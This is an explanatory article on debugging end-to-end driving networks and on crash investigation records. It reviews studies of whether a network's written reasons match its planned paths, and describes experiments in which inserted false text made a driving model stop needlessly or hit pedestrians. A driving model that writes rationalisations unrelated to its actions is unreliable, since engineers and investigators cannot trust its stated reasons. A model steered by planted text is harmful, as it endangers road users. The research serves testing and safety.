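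The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads for a few hours each morning and afternoon until it had solved the problem, and Waymo refused. Koopman argues that Waymo should have stopped operating near school buses, whose stops and timetables are public. This seems right, since Waymo took only a day to impose such a restriction when the hazard was flooding.

By November 2026, most of the known violations had happened after the repair was supposedly complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Between 25 September and 14 November 2025, it received 12 that it linked to the fault. At that rate, it would have received about 30 more in the roughly 19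 school weeks from April to early November. Something has evidently improved, although citations cover only the violations that a camera or a police officer recorded.

### What a regression suite cannot detect

A regression suite is a stored set of scenarios that every new version must pass. It is good at catching known failures that return, but how well it rules out new ones depends on its size. If a new version passes all 10,000 stored scenarios that the old one passed, the rule of three puts the negative flip rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence, provided the scenarios represent ordinary driving. A fleet that meets a million such situations a day could still have 300 new failures a day.

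Even average scores can be misleading when the test suite is small. On the 56 scenarios, the updated Diffusion Planner with replay looked slightly better than the original. When Li and colleagues tested both on 630 scenarios, the updated version scored 0.820 and the original 0.851.

A suite also can't reveal damage to kinds of driving it doesn't contain, so a developer who tests only the groups under repair can miss it. Li and colleagues left one group, labelled "high-speed", out of all the updates. In the main run, replay limited forgetting on the seven trained groups to 0.3 metres of path error, but the error on the high-speed group rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. Part of this rise may come from a technical change in how they used the starting weights.

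A test suite also needs to run its stored scenes in a simulator, because an open-loop check, which compares planned paths with recorded human driving, can approve a worse version. Li and colleagues calculated that approving every version whose planned paths lay closer to the human driving than before would have let through six of the 12 PlanTF versions. All six scored lower than the original in closed loop. However, the simulator's own errors can also hide a failure.

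Once engineers train the network on the stored bridge scenes in a test suite, passing those scenes shows only that the network has learned them. They also need to test on bridges held back from training, preferably in other places and other light. Even then, each scene is usually scored only as a pass or a fail, so the suite can miss a shrinking safety margin. For example, a network that stopped two metres short of a pedestrian before retraining and stops ten centimetres short afterwards passes both times.

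Some failures involve more than the driving software. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked for help when it was unsure. A test suite built from Waymo's recordings could have checked for both behaviours, and the car would have passed those checks.

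## Whether a network's explanations show why it acted

After the unneeded stop, an engineer could ask the network why it braked and get a clear answer about a lorry. That answer helps only if it is related to why the network braked. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what caused the output, and plausible if it sounds right to a person. Driving networks can now produce plausible explanations quite easily, but tests of whether these are faithful have had mixed and often poor results.

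### Tesla's answer to the debugging problem

Tesla gave up modules that were easier to debug, so engineers need another way to find out what went wrong. Elluswamy said in 2025 that they can prompt the same network for other outputs, including objects, traffic signs, road boundaries and which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. The network can also produce a 3D reconstruction of the scene, which an engineer can rotate on a screen to check whether the car is keeping clear of an obstacle. It can answer questions in plain language too, including why it made a decision. According to Elluswamy, these outputs help engineers interpret the network and give "some guarantees around the safety of the entire system".

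The car does not need written explanations to drive. Elluswamy said that reasoning in detail about everything would take too long, so the network can output the controls directly and reason at length only where necessary. Most events may therefore have no explanation written at the time, and an engineer who wants one has to request it later.

The talk included no figures on how often these outputs match the cause of an action, and one of its clips shows how easily an observer can assume a cause. A car ahead on a motorway spun towards a barrier, and the Tesla braked at about 4 m/s² before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back. Elluswamy took this as a sign that the network had predicted the rebound. It may have, but a network that brakes whenever a car ahead points sideways would have braked in the same way.

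### Learning the wrong cause

Imitation training favours any pattern that predicts what the driver did, even if the driver was responding to something else. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary network that sees both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can match the recordings by braking when the light is on. When it drives by itself, nothing turns the light on, and it fails to brake for a pedestrian. With the dashboard covered, the same network learns to use the road and drives well.

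The copycat problem, in which a network continues the car's recent motion regardless of the road, is the same kind of error. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the network chooses an action ten times a second. A network that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong in two of its 600 choices each minute, when the braking starts and when it ends. It agrees with the driver 99.7% of the time, but it would never start to brake by itself.

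De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Pong, this improved the network's predictions of recorded play but made it worse at playing. They also reproduced another team's results from driving in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

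To fix this, they trained a network that can act on any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets, and kept the subset that performed best. This method assumes that the inputs are already meaningful variables, which camera pixels are not.

The problem has persisted since at least 2021, when *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* addressed the "inertia problem" in driving networks. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes planners that still rely on the car's own motion instead of the scene around it. *CausalVAD* (2026) tests for this by giving a planner false speed readings, such as zero or 100 metres a second, and reports a training method that reduces it. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026) still listed such shortcuts as an open problem in end-to-end driving.

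The unneeded stop could therefore have two causes. The shadow might make the network brake lightly, and the car's slowing might then make the network keep braking until the car stopped. An explanation that included only the shadow would leave out the second cause, which made the stop dangerous.

### Maps of influential pixels

A pixel map colours each part of a camera image by how much it contributed to the output. The simplest kind uses the slope of the braking with respect to each pixel's brightness, meaning how much the braking would change if the pixel became slightly lighter. Integrated gradients is a more elaborate method, and Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, include it in a software toolkit for inspecting networks. It averages the slope along a path from a neutral "baseline" image x′ to the real image x:

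contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The choice of method and baseline can determine the result. Suppose a network brakes fully for a patch of road with a brightness below 0.3, doesn't brake for one above 0.5, and reduces its braking steadily in between. The bridge's shadow has a brightness of 0.1.

| Method | Contribution of the shadow to the braking |
|---|---|
| Slope at the shadow's brightness | 0 |
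| Integrated gradients, starting from black (0) | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from sunlit road (0.6) | 1 |

The slope is zero because a slightly lighter shadow would also have caused full braking. The black baseline gives zero because the network also brakes fully for black. Only the last map highlights the shadow, and an engineer would choose its baseline only if they already suspected that darkness mattered.

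Engineers can test a map by using it to predict how altering some pixels will change the output, then altering those pixels to check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes "infidelity". Engineers still need this test when a map looks convincing. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studied training methods meant to improve the maps of general image models with planted shortcuts. The methods made the maps look more sensible fairly consistently, but improved their faithfulness much less consistently. One method reduced the models' dependence on the shortcut but made the maps less faithful.

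If a map highlighted the shadow, engineers could test whether the shadow caused the unneeded stop. The map would not show whether the network treated the shadow as a lorry, a kerb or a hole in the road. If the map did not highlight the shadow, the shadow could still have caused the stop.

### Objects and answers to questions

Auxiliary outputs come from the same network as the controls, but the last steps of the calculation differ:

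h = g(camera video)
controls = A(h)
objects = B(h)

Here h stands for the numbers that both outputs share. A and B can use different parts of h, so the network can list a pedestrian and keep driving, or brake without listing anything. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues designed their safety guard around this possible mismatch. They describe the detections and the scene map in TransFuser v6 as traffic facts that the network computes but never enforces on its command. Their guard relied mainly on those outputs and reduced collisions with pedestrians, so the network had probably detected some of the people it would otherwise have hit.

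If Tesla's network listed a lorry under the bridge just before the car braked, engineers would have good reason to suspect a perception error. More recordings could strengthen the case. If a false lorry appeared before 90 of 100 unneeded stops, but on only one in 1,000 ordinary drives under bridges, false lorries and unneeded stops would clearly be linked. But something else in h could produce both, so the link wouldn't prove that the false lorry caused the braking, and an empty list would prove even less about the cause.

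Questions in plain language raise the same difficulty. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions about what affects a car in real street scenes. An object counts as an active cause if its absence over the preceding two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. At a junction, the green light the car is obeying is an active cause. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb could become one by stepping out, and a parked car at the side is irrelevant.

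Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving. The best answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. The researchers also described changes to the scene in words and compared each model's new path with a reference path. They found no correlation across the models between accuracy on the questions and accuracy on the paths, though with so few models they could easily have missed a moderate one. The reference paths also came from software, since nobody can record what a driver would have done in a different scene. Still, the result gives no reason to treat a model's good answer about a scene as an explanation of its driving.

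### Probes inside the network

A probe is a small formula that engineers train to read some property, such as the presence of a lorry, from the numbers inside a network, which are called activations:

p(lorry) = σ(v · h + c)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, engineers fit v and c to labelled recordings, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe gives 0.9 as the car approaches the bridge, the activations contain information that normally goes with a lorry. This would be a useful clue even if the list of objects were empty. But the network may not use that information to brake. It could encode "lorry ahead" in one activation and brake according to another, in which case even a perfectly accurate probe would not explain the braking.

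Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Engineers run the network on the recording and on a copy with the shadow edited out. Then they run the original again, but overwrite some activations with those from the edited copy, and calculate

recovery = (patched − original) ÷ (edited − original)

Suppose the network brakes at 6 m/s² with the shadow, not at all without it, and at 1.5 m/s² with the patch. The recovery is (1.5 − 6) ÷ (0 − 6), or 75%, so these activations carry most of the shadow's effect. They may also carry other information, and mixing activations from two runs can put the network in a state that never occurs on the road. Challagundla and colleagues demonstrate their toolkit on an image model that does not drive, so it is still unclear how well such methods work on a large driving network.

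In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models that receive camera images and text giving the car's speed, past motion and route. In the final layer of one model, the calculation of the path gave 1.8% of its attention (the weight it puts on each earlier item) to the images and 27% to that text. Attention doesn't prove influence, so they also trained a model without images or written reasoning. It scored 92.5 in closed-loop tests, against 92.4 for a model with both. Without the text about speed, motion and route, the score fell to 79.2. A model can evidently score well in such a test while hardly using its cameras, even if it writes fluently about what they show.

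### Reasons written before the action

Some recent networks write a reason and then produce a path, but this order does not guarantee that the reason influences the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that in some designs both outputs come from shared visual features and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. When the path does depend on the text, it usually also depends on image information that does not pass through the text.

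*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the network chose its action. If the reasoning reflects that choice, overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must produce a right turn, and the network must not be able to bypass the reasoning and recover the original plan from the images. A reason that matches the path can still fail this test, because the network may have chosen the path by other means. But a reason that contradicts the path can't correctly explain it, so researchers can start by counting contradictions.

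In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving network from NVIDIA with 10 billion weights, by hand. Each output had a stated reason and a planned path. They judged 50 of the reasons unreliable, mostly because the images did not support them. One referred to a vehicle directly ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the planned path, so only about half of the outputs had both a reliable reason and a matching path. The researchers had picked scenes for variety, so the proportion in everyday driving could be quite different. A mismatch was still a useful warning, since seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74.

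In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) compared only the direction described in the text with the direction of the path. When Alpamayo 1.5's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would predict. The true agreement may be higher, because they judged direction from the end of the path without allowing for bends in the road, where a car can move left within its lane and still end up further to the right. On the same measure, a research network called AutoVLA matched in 187 of 202 scenes.

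### Changing the stated reason

Manalu and colleagues then edited the text and had each network plan a path from the result. The table shows how far each edit moved the path, as a share of how far blanking out the cameras moved it. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, so a figure can fall slightly below zero.

| Edit to the written reason | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
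|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 19% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replaced by meaningless dots | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Decision taken from another scene | 1% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Decision negated | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |
| Decision rewritten as a different one | 8% | −1% | 15% | 19% |

The presence of text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than its meaning does. AutoVLA's high agreement on direction is therefore poor evidence that its reasons guide its driving. Meaning does affect Alpamayo 1.5, but deleting its reason moves the path no more than rewording it does. A false reason can therefore change what Alpamayo 1.5 does, even though the network would usually plan much the same path without a reason.

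*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, found the same contrast in the CARLA simulator. Throughout a drive on an empty road, the researchers inserted a text that had made ORION brake. The text shortened the planned path at 82% of steps. The same words in random order did so at 81%, and the word "depicts", repeated, did so at 90%. ORION's text still agreed with its driving more often than Alpamayo's did, presumably because the text and the driving both responded to the same images.

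On the same empty road, text about a car ahead made Alpamayo 1.5 travel 20 metres less than usual in about six seconds. On a second empty road, the network got stuck in all four runs without any interference, while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced this text with text about accelerating, the network completed all four runs. This is the closest published match to the unneeded stop, and the false reasons may well have helped keep the car stuck. However, the replacement proves only that different text can get the car moving. Alpamayo was trained on real recordings, so CARLA's images were unfamiliar to it, and the text probably had more influence than it would on a real road.

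A strong link between text and action also means that false text can cause a crash. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text describing a clear road, Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. Without the inserted text, it had stopped every time. The false text made no difference when a stationary car filled the lane.

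Two NVIDIA researchers, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), report more favourable evidence in *Lost in Fog*. They added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the images of 1,996 real scenes and ran them through Alpamayo R1, the older version. When the explanation changed, the path moved 5.3 times as far on average as when the explanation stayed the same. A developer could therefore treat a changed explanation as a warning that the path may have shifted. This does not show that the explanation affects the path, since fog can disturb each separately.

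Training may make a network's explanations better reflect why it acted. Foutter and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often improved Alpamayo's paths while its reasoning stayed the same or got worse, because the training mainly rewarded the path. They then trained a network with an extra reward for reasons that fit the images, the decision and the path. On artificial test scenes, this network responded 1.6 times as well to changes as an existing network. They acknowledge that even perfectly consistent text could be a rationalisation.

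If the network wrote a reason just before the unneeded stop, engineers would at least have a record of the text it was working from. They could then replay the moment with the reason deleted or altered to see whether the network still brakes. They would have to test the version of the network in that car, because results differ so much between networks.

### Counterfactual replay

In counterfactual replay, engineers test the driving directly by running the recorded input through the same version of the network with one thing changed and seeing whether the action changes. Here are invented results for the unneeded stop.

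| Input to the network | Hardest braking |
|---|---|
| The original recording | 6.0 m/s² |
| An equally large patch of road elsewhere repainted | 5.9 m/s² |
| The shadow repainted as sunlit road | 0.2 m/s² |
| The shadow kept, but the speed readings held at 30 m/s | 2.1 m/s² |

The first run checks that the failure is repeatable, and the second checks that the network isn't just reacting to signs of editing. The third shows that the car would not have braked hard without the shadow. The fourth suggests that the shadow alone caused only moderate braking and that the car's own slowing made the network brake harder. However, the speed readings in the fourth run contradict the video, which shows the car slowing down, so the network may be reacting to that conflict.

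If a shadow is visible to three cameras for five seconds, at 36 frames a second, engineers have to repaint 540 images to remove it from the video. Manalu and colleagues compared three programs for removing objects, chose the one whose results human judges rated most realistic, and discarded any edit that left a trace, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. When they removed an object that a network had given as its reason, the new explanation never mentioned it as present, but the new path did not always match the new explanation. Replaying the edited video is also an open-loop test, so engineers need a simulator to see whether the car would have driven on safely.

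Some planners keep an internal list of objects, which makes objects easier to remove. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deletes one entry at a time and measures how far the planned path moves. The researchers first tried this on a simple artificial planner in which they had planted false causes, such as roadside mailboxes that made it brake. The mailboxes influenced the planner slightly more than real hazards did, so influence alone couldn't show which reactions were mistakes. Only 34% of flags were right when the researchers flagged every highly influential object as a false cause, but 95% were right when they flagged only those that also could not physically affect the car.

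In SparseDrive, a real trained planner, an object that mattered had 9.5 times as much influence on average as an irrelevant one. But in individual frames, an irrelevant object could move the path as far as a real hazard.

This method would probably miss the cause of the unneeded stop. A shadow is not on the list of objects, so the method cannot delete it. If the planner had mistaken the shadow for a lorry, deleting the lorry would show that it influenced the stop. But the physical check relies on the planner's own detections, so a lorry in the car's lane would pass as a good reason to brake.

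### A later reason and a changed input

When engineers ask a network after a crash why it acted, it generates the answer in a new calculation, which may share little with the one that moved the car. Training can make this worse. Song and colleagues had a language model write the explanations for their training data and gave it the path the human driver went on to take. A network trained on such examples learns to write a reason that fits a known outcome.

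In their most telling test, the researchers reversed the sideways part of the car's past motion and left the images unchanged. The planned path changed direction, but in every sample they inspected from one model, the text still gave reasons for the original, correct turn. Anyone who read only the text would have attributed the new path to the images, when it came from the motion history. The researchers found the real cause by changing the input and watching the path.

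An intervention does not fully explain why the network acted either. Suppose the shadow and the glare of the low sun could each trigger the action.

| Input | If it takes both to make the network brake | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow and glare | Brakes | Brakes |
| Glare only | Drives on | Brakes |
| Shadow only | Drives on | Brakes |
| Neither | Drives on | Drives on |

If the crash required both the shadow and the glare, an engineer who removes only the shadow will find that it mattered but may never discover the glare. If either was enough to cause the crash, removing only the shadow changes nothing, and the engineer may wrongly rule it out as a cause. Ten possible triggers can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and nobody can be sure that the list of triggers is complete.

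Even a complete table would apply to only one recording. It would not show why training produced the reaction or whether the car will brake at the next bridge. Engineers can get closer to answering the second question by replaying recordings from many bridges, with and without the shadow. If removing the shadow prevents the braking at nearly all of them, they can predict where the fault will return without knowing how the network represents a shadow.

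## What crash investigators can learn

To replay a crash through a driving network, investigators need the camera input and the exact version of the software that was driving. They usually start with a wrecked car, some witnesses and whatever data the car and its maker saved, which rarely includes either. From this they can often find out what the driver did, and sometimes whether the system was on, but they need much more evidence to find out why a network braked.

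### The records a crash can leave

Most new cars contain an event data recorder, a small memory that saves a few seconds of measurements when it senses a crash. American rules don't require carmakers to fit one, but any recorder they do fit must store the speed, accelerator position and brake use twice a second for the five seconds before the crash. In December 2024 NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second for later models. Carmakers must ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is on sale, so the police or a family's expert can decode the data without the carmaker's help.

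The recorder's data can survive a fire. After a Tesla burnt out near Houston in 2021, early reports said nobody was in the driver's seat. The NTSB's laboratory repaired the recorder with its manufacturer's help. The data showed that the driver's seat belt was buckled and that the driver had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8%.

Investigators depend more on the carmaker for the other records.

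| Record | What it shows | How long it lasts | Who holds it | Who can decode it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, pedals and seat belts in the last seconds | For good if an airbag fired; otherwise until a later event overwrites it | The car's owner | Anyone with the tool |
| Logs of driver inputs | Pedals, steering and warnings over a longer time | Until the car overwrites them, unless someone saves a copy | The car, and the maker after an upload | Mainly the maker |
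| Engagement status | Whether the system was on, and when it went off | As for the logs | The car and the maker | Mainly the maker |
| Video | The road, and in some cars the driver | Until the car overwrites it, unless someone saves a copy | The car, and the maker after an upload | Anyone, if the file is intact |
| Telematics | Data the car sends over the mobile network | As long as the maker keeps it | The maker | The maker |
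| Internal outputs | Detected objects, the planned path | Only if the maker chose to save them | The maker | The maker |

NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telematics had missed. The agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a summary of its inquiry into Tesla's older Autopilot system, explains that Tesla receives crash data only if the car has a mobile connection and the antenna survives the crash. Even then, Tesla largely receives data only for crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that American police record.

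The event data recorder can miss the braking in an unneeded stop because it covers only a short period before impact. Suppose the car brakes from 30 m/s at 6 m/s², comes to a standstill after five seconds, and a lorry hits it 12 seconds later. A five-second recorder would contain eleven speed readings, all of them zero. A 20-second recorder would cover the whole stop and show whether the driver had touched the brake. Neither would record what the network was reacting to.

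### A pedal at 100%

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove along a residential street with a 30 mph speed limit in Katy, Texas. The street ends at a junction where traffic must turn right, but the car went straight, crossed a lawn and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

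Three days later, Elluswamy gave a different account on X, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He wrote that the driver had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator, had reached 73 mph, and was still pressing the pedal after the crash. NTSB published its first findings on 15 July. Based on data recovered from the car, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) states that the driver had engaged FSD and then overrode it with the accelerator at 100%, and that the car was going more than 70 mph when it crashed.

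Investigators could quickly settle who had commanded the acceleration because a sensor measures the pedal's position directly, and reading it doesn't require understanding a neural network. The data would have been just as useful if the car's driving system had been modular.

The pedal data don't show whether the driver meant to accelerate, mistook one pedal for the other or had lost consciousness with a foot on the accelerator. It's also unclear from NTSB's summary whether the network was still steering when the car failed to turn. The Next Web reports that the driver's phone contained a search for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which is evidence of an opinion about the software but not of what happened that evening.

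NTSB calls its findings preliminary and has not yet determined the probable cause, which could include the car's design as well as the driver's actions. For example, NTSB may ask whether a car should obey a fully pressed accelerator when its software has identified the street's speed limit as 30 mph. Several headlines went further than the findings. The Next Web wrote that NTSB had found the driver, not FSD, to be the cause. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) was more careful.

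### Two cars that stopped in live lanes

The two publicly recorded crashes most like the unneeded stop happened in October 2025. In both, a 2020 Model 3 was stopped in a lane of a fast road at night when another vehicle hit it and killed the driver.

The first crash happened on Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, at about 9.25 pm on 6 October. An articulated lorry tried to avoid the Tesla but clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry. The Florida Highway Patrol could not explain why the Tesla had stopped. According to Popa, the second crash happened just after 3 am on 31 October on Loop 202 in Mesa, Arizona, where a Ford F-350 pickup hit the Tesla across its whole rear.

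News reports on the Florida crash did not mention driver assistance. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* linked the two by matching the crash to one of the reports that Tesla has to file with NHTSA. The city, model, month and fatal outcome agreed, and the time was within minutes of the one police gave. The match is convincing, though no authority has confirmed it. In the report, Tesla gave the system's status as "Verified Engaged", the car's movement as "Stopped" and its speed as 0 mph. Tesla redacted its description of the crash, the software version, and whether the system was meant to work on that road. Electrek found the same combination for the Arizona crash.

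Electrek suspects phantom braking (braking for an obstacle that isn't there), but acknowledges that a medical emergency is also possible. At least two other explanations are possible, and investigators could use ordinary logs to distinguish all four.

| Why the car might have stopped | What the logs would probably contain |
|---|---|
| The system braked for something that wasn't there | A braking command from the system, with no pedal input and no earlier warnings to the driver |
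| The driver stopped responding, and the system halted the car | A series of unanswered warnings, then gradual braking |
| The driver braked | Pressure on the brake pedal, after which the system switched off |
| A part of the car failed | Fault codes or a loss of power |

Only the first possibility would require anyone to explain the software's decision. Tesla indicated in the Florida report that it holds both recorder data and telematics, so it can probably already rule out most of these possibilities.

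"Verified Engaged" also doesn't establish that the system was fully controlling the car when it crashed. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which governs these reports, a system counts as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash was over. Even a driver's failed attempt to switch it on counts. The Florida driver could have switched the system off by braking to a halt, and the report could still have looked the same if the lorry arrived within 30 seconds. In Katy, the system was engaged while the driver's foot controlled the speed.

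The public record does not show whether either car was running an end-to-end driving network. The redacted reports don't distinguish FSD from Autopilot, which Tesla originally built from modules. Even if a car was running FSD, the answer would depend on the version, because Tesla moved FSD to a single network in stages. Neither crash can therefore count as evidence against end-to-end networks.

### What carmakers must report, and what Tesla redacts

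The order under which Tesla filed those reports dates from 2021, and the current version took effect in June 2025. It covers both driver assistance and driverless systems. A company must report a crash within five days of hearing about it, whether or not it has confirmed the facts, if the system was engaged and one of these things happened:

- somebody died or went to hospital for treatment,
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user,
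- an airbag deployed.

A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything. If it stops for no reason and two cars collide behind it, the company has to report the crash when somebody alleges that the stop contributed. Companies that don't report properly risk penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

The order still misses most unneeded stops, because a stop without a crash doesn't have to be reported. Since 2025, driver-assistance crashes have also been exempt if the only serious consequence was that the car needed towing, as Consumer Reports pointed out. That exemption covers many rear-end collisions, because a hit from behind often doesn't set off the airbags. Operators of driverless cars must still report these crashes, and must include even minor damage in a monthly report.

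NHTSA intends to publish the reports and lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the system, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written description of the crash. Tesla redacted all three in the Florida report. In the description, a company must put brackets around the particular words it wants to withhold, and NHTSA asks it to keep such claims narrow. NHTSA may reject any confidentiality claim.

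Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* counts nearly 4,000 Tesla reports, about 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports. It finds that Tesla withheld the description in 99.9% of them, which would leave about four that the public can read. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Electrek dates Tesla's practice to 2019, two years before the reporting order existed, so that date must be wrong or refer to when older crashes happened. By 15 October 2026, Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes to redacted reports.

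Tesla's large share of the reports does not show that its cars crash more often. Electrek believes Tesla's customers drive more miles with such systems than other companies' customers do. NHTSA noted in 2024 that most of the rival companies it questioned relied mainly on customers to tell them about crashes, so they probably miss more crashes than Tesla does.

According to Electrek, Tesla justifies the redactions by saying it would "suffer financial harm" if the information became public. Tesla explained its legal position more fully in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter about related data it had sent to NHTSA on 22 reported crashes. The letter cites Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act, which protects confidential commercial information, and NHTSA's own rules for such claims. Tesla argues that releasing the data would cause "substantial competitive harm"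 by revealing what its software can do, which data its cars capture and send, and how the company investigates incidents. It made the same kind of request in March 2026 for data on eight more crashes.

This argument is stronger for full logs than for short descriptions of crashes. A competitor could learn from a full log which signals Tesla collects, but would probably gain little from reading that the car braked for no apparent reason and a lorry hit it 12 seconds later. Other carmakers publish such descriptions, apparently without harm. Tesla itself has released similar facts when they supported its case, as it did within three days of the Katy crash.

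NHTSA receives the complete reports, and the redactions only keep information from the public. Police forces are in a weaker position because they mostly can't decode Tesla's data themselves. Electrek has asked several whether Tesla gave them the raw data or only its own interpretation.

### What NHTSA has obtained

In the Autopilot inquiry that led to a recall in December 2023, NHTSA staff reviewed 956 crashes. They used onboard video, event data recorders and logs for 446 of these, but relied mainly on Tesla's written descriptions for the other 510, only some of which had video and logs. They could not classify 131 of the 956 crashes, about one in seven.

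For 109 crashes in which a Tesla ran into something ahead, the records were good enough to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, it was visible for at least five seconds. NHTSA could check the driver's response in 135 crashes, and in 82% of those the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. NHTSA concluded from this that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It found a safety defect without having to explain why the software had failed to brake.

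By March 2026 NHTSA had three open inquiries into FSD, including one into Tesla's crash reporting. Another, opened in October 2025 with 58 incidents, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. By December the number of documented violations had reached 80, according to Electrek (2026), with 62 from drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla's reports and four from the media. A car that runs a red light without hitting anything causes no reportable crash, so NHTSA depends on drivers to complain about their own cars. Tesla asked in January for more time to answer NHTSA's questions, and asked again in February, one day before the extended deadline.

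The third inquiry concerns glare, fog and dust, and it has gone furthest. NHTSA began it in October 2024 and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage before a possible recall. It now covers 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that poor visibility was impairing its cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

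Tesla told NHTSA that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Replay could test this kind of counterfactual claim, but NHTSA's summary attributes it only to Tesla's own analysis. Tesla also said that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

The significance of "never detected" also depends on the car's software. In a car running a single network, the phrase would normally refer to the list of objects, an auxiliary output that the driving may not depend on. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before Tesla gave most customers an end-to-end version, so the list probably did feed that car's planner.

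On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). For each crash, NHTSA asked for the software version, the recorder data, the messages exchanged between the car's computers, the video, the warnings shown to the driver and drawings of the system's planned path. It also asked how many training examples contained fog, glare or dust, and how Tesla defines a "regression" between versions. In another request, Tesla must list every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking related to poor visibility, and describe any trade-offs, such as obstacles that the system then missed. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering this last request.

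These questions are thorough and go well beyond the crash itself, but the defect that NHTSA alleges is in the function that detects poor visibility and warns the driver. That function is much easier to judge than the driving network because it has a stated job, and NHTSA asks for its thresholds and its counts of false alarms and misses. None of NHTSA's 24 requests is for the network's weights or for a chance to run it.

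Outsiders will see little of what Tesla provides. When Tesla answered an earlier round of questions in the summer of 2025, it claimed confidentiality for the entire response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that no public version exists. RDW's safety file in the Netherlands is not public either.

NHTSA also sends teams to individual crashes. Its investigation of the Katy crash is one of 46 special investigations of Tesla's driver assistance in the past decade, according to the Associated Press.

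### What it would take to find the cause

Suppose the logs of the unneeded stop show that the system braked by itself. To find out why, investigators would have to rerun the network, which requires four things.

Investigators need the exact weights of the network that was driving at the time of the crash. Developers replace the network every few weeks or months, and each update overwrites the version in the car, so the carmaker has to keep a copy of every release. When a crash happens, the car should also save a fingerprint of its weights, a short number calculated from all of them, so that investigators can check that they have the right copy.

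They need the sensor input as the network received it. Ordinary video files are compressed, which discards detail and alters the pixels, and they may leave out frames or whole cameras. The recording also has to start early enough. In the example, the car begins to brake 17 seconds before the lorry hits it. If the network works from the last 30 seconds of video, as in Elluswamy's illustration, investigators need the input from 47 seconds before the crash. With the camera figures from that illustration and 1.5 bytes per pixel, this comes to

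7 × 36 × 5,000,000 × 1.5 × 47 ≈ 89 billion bytes

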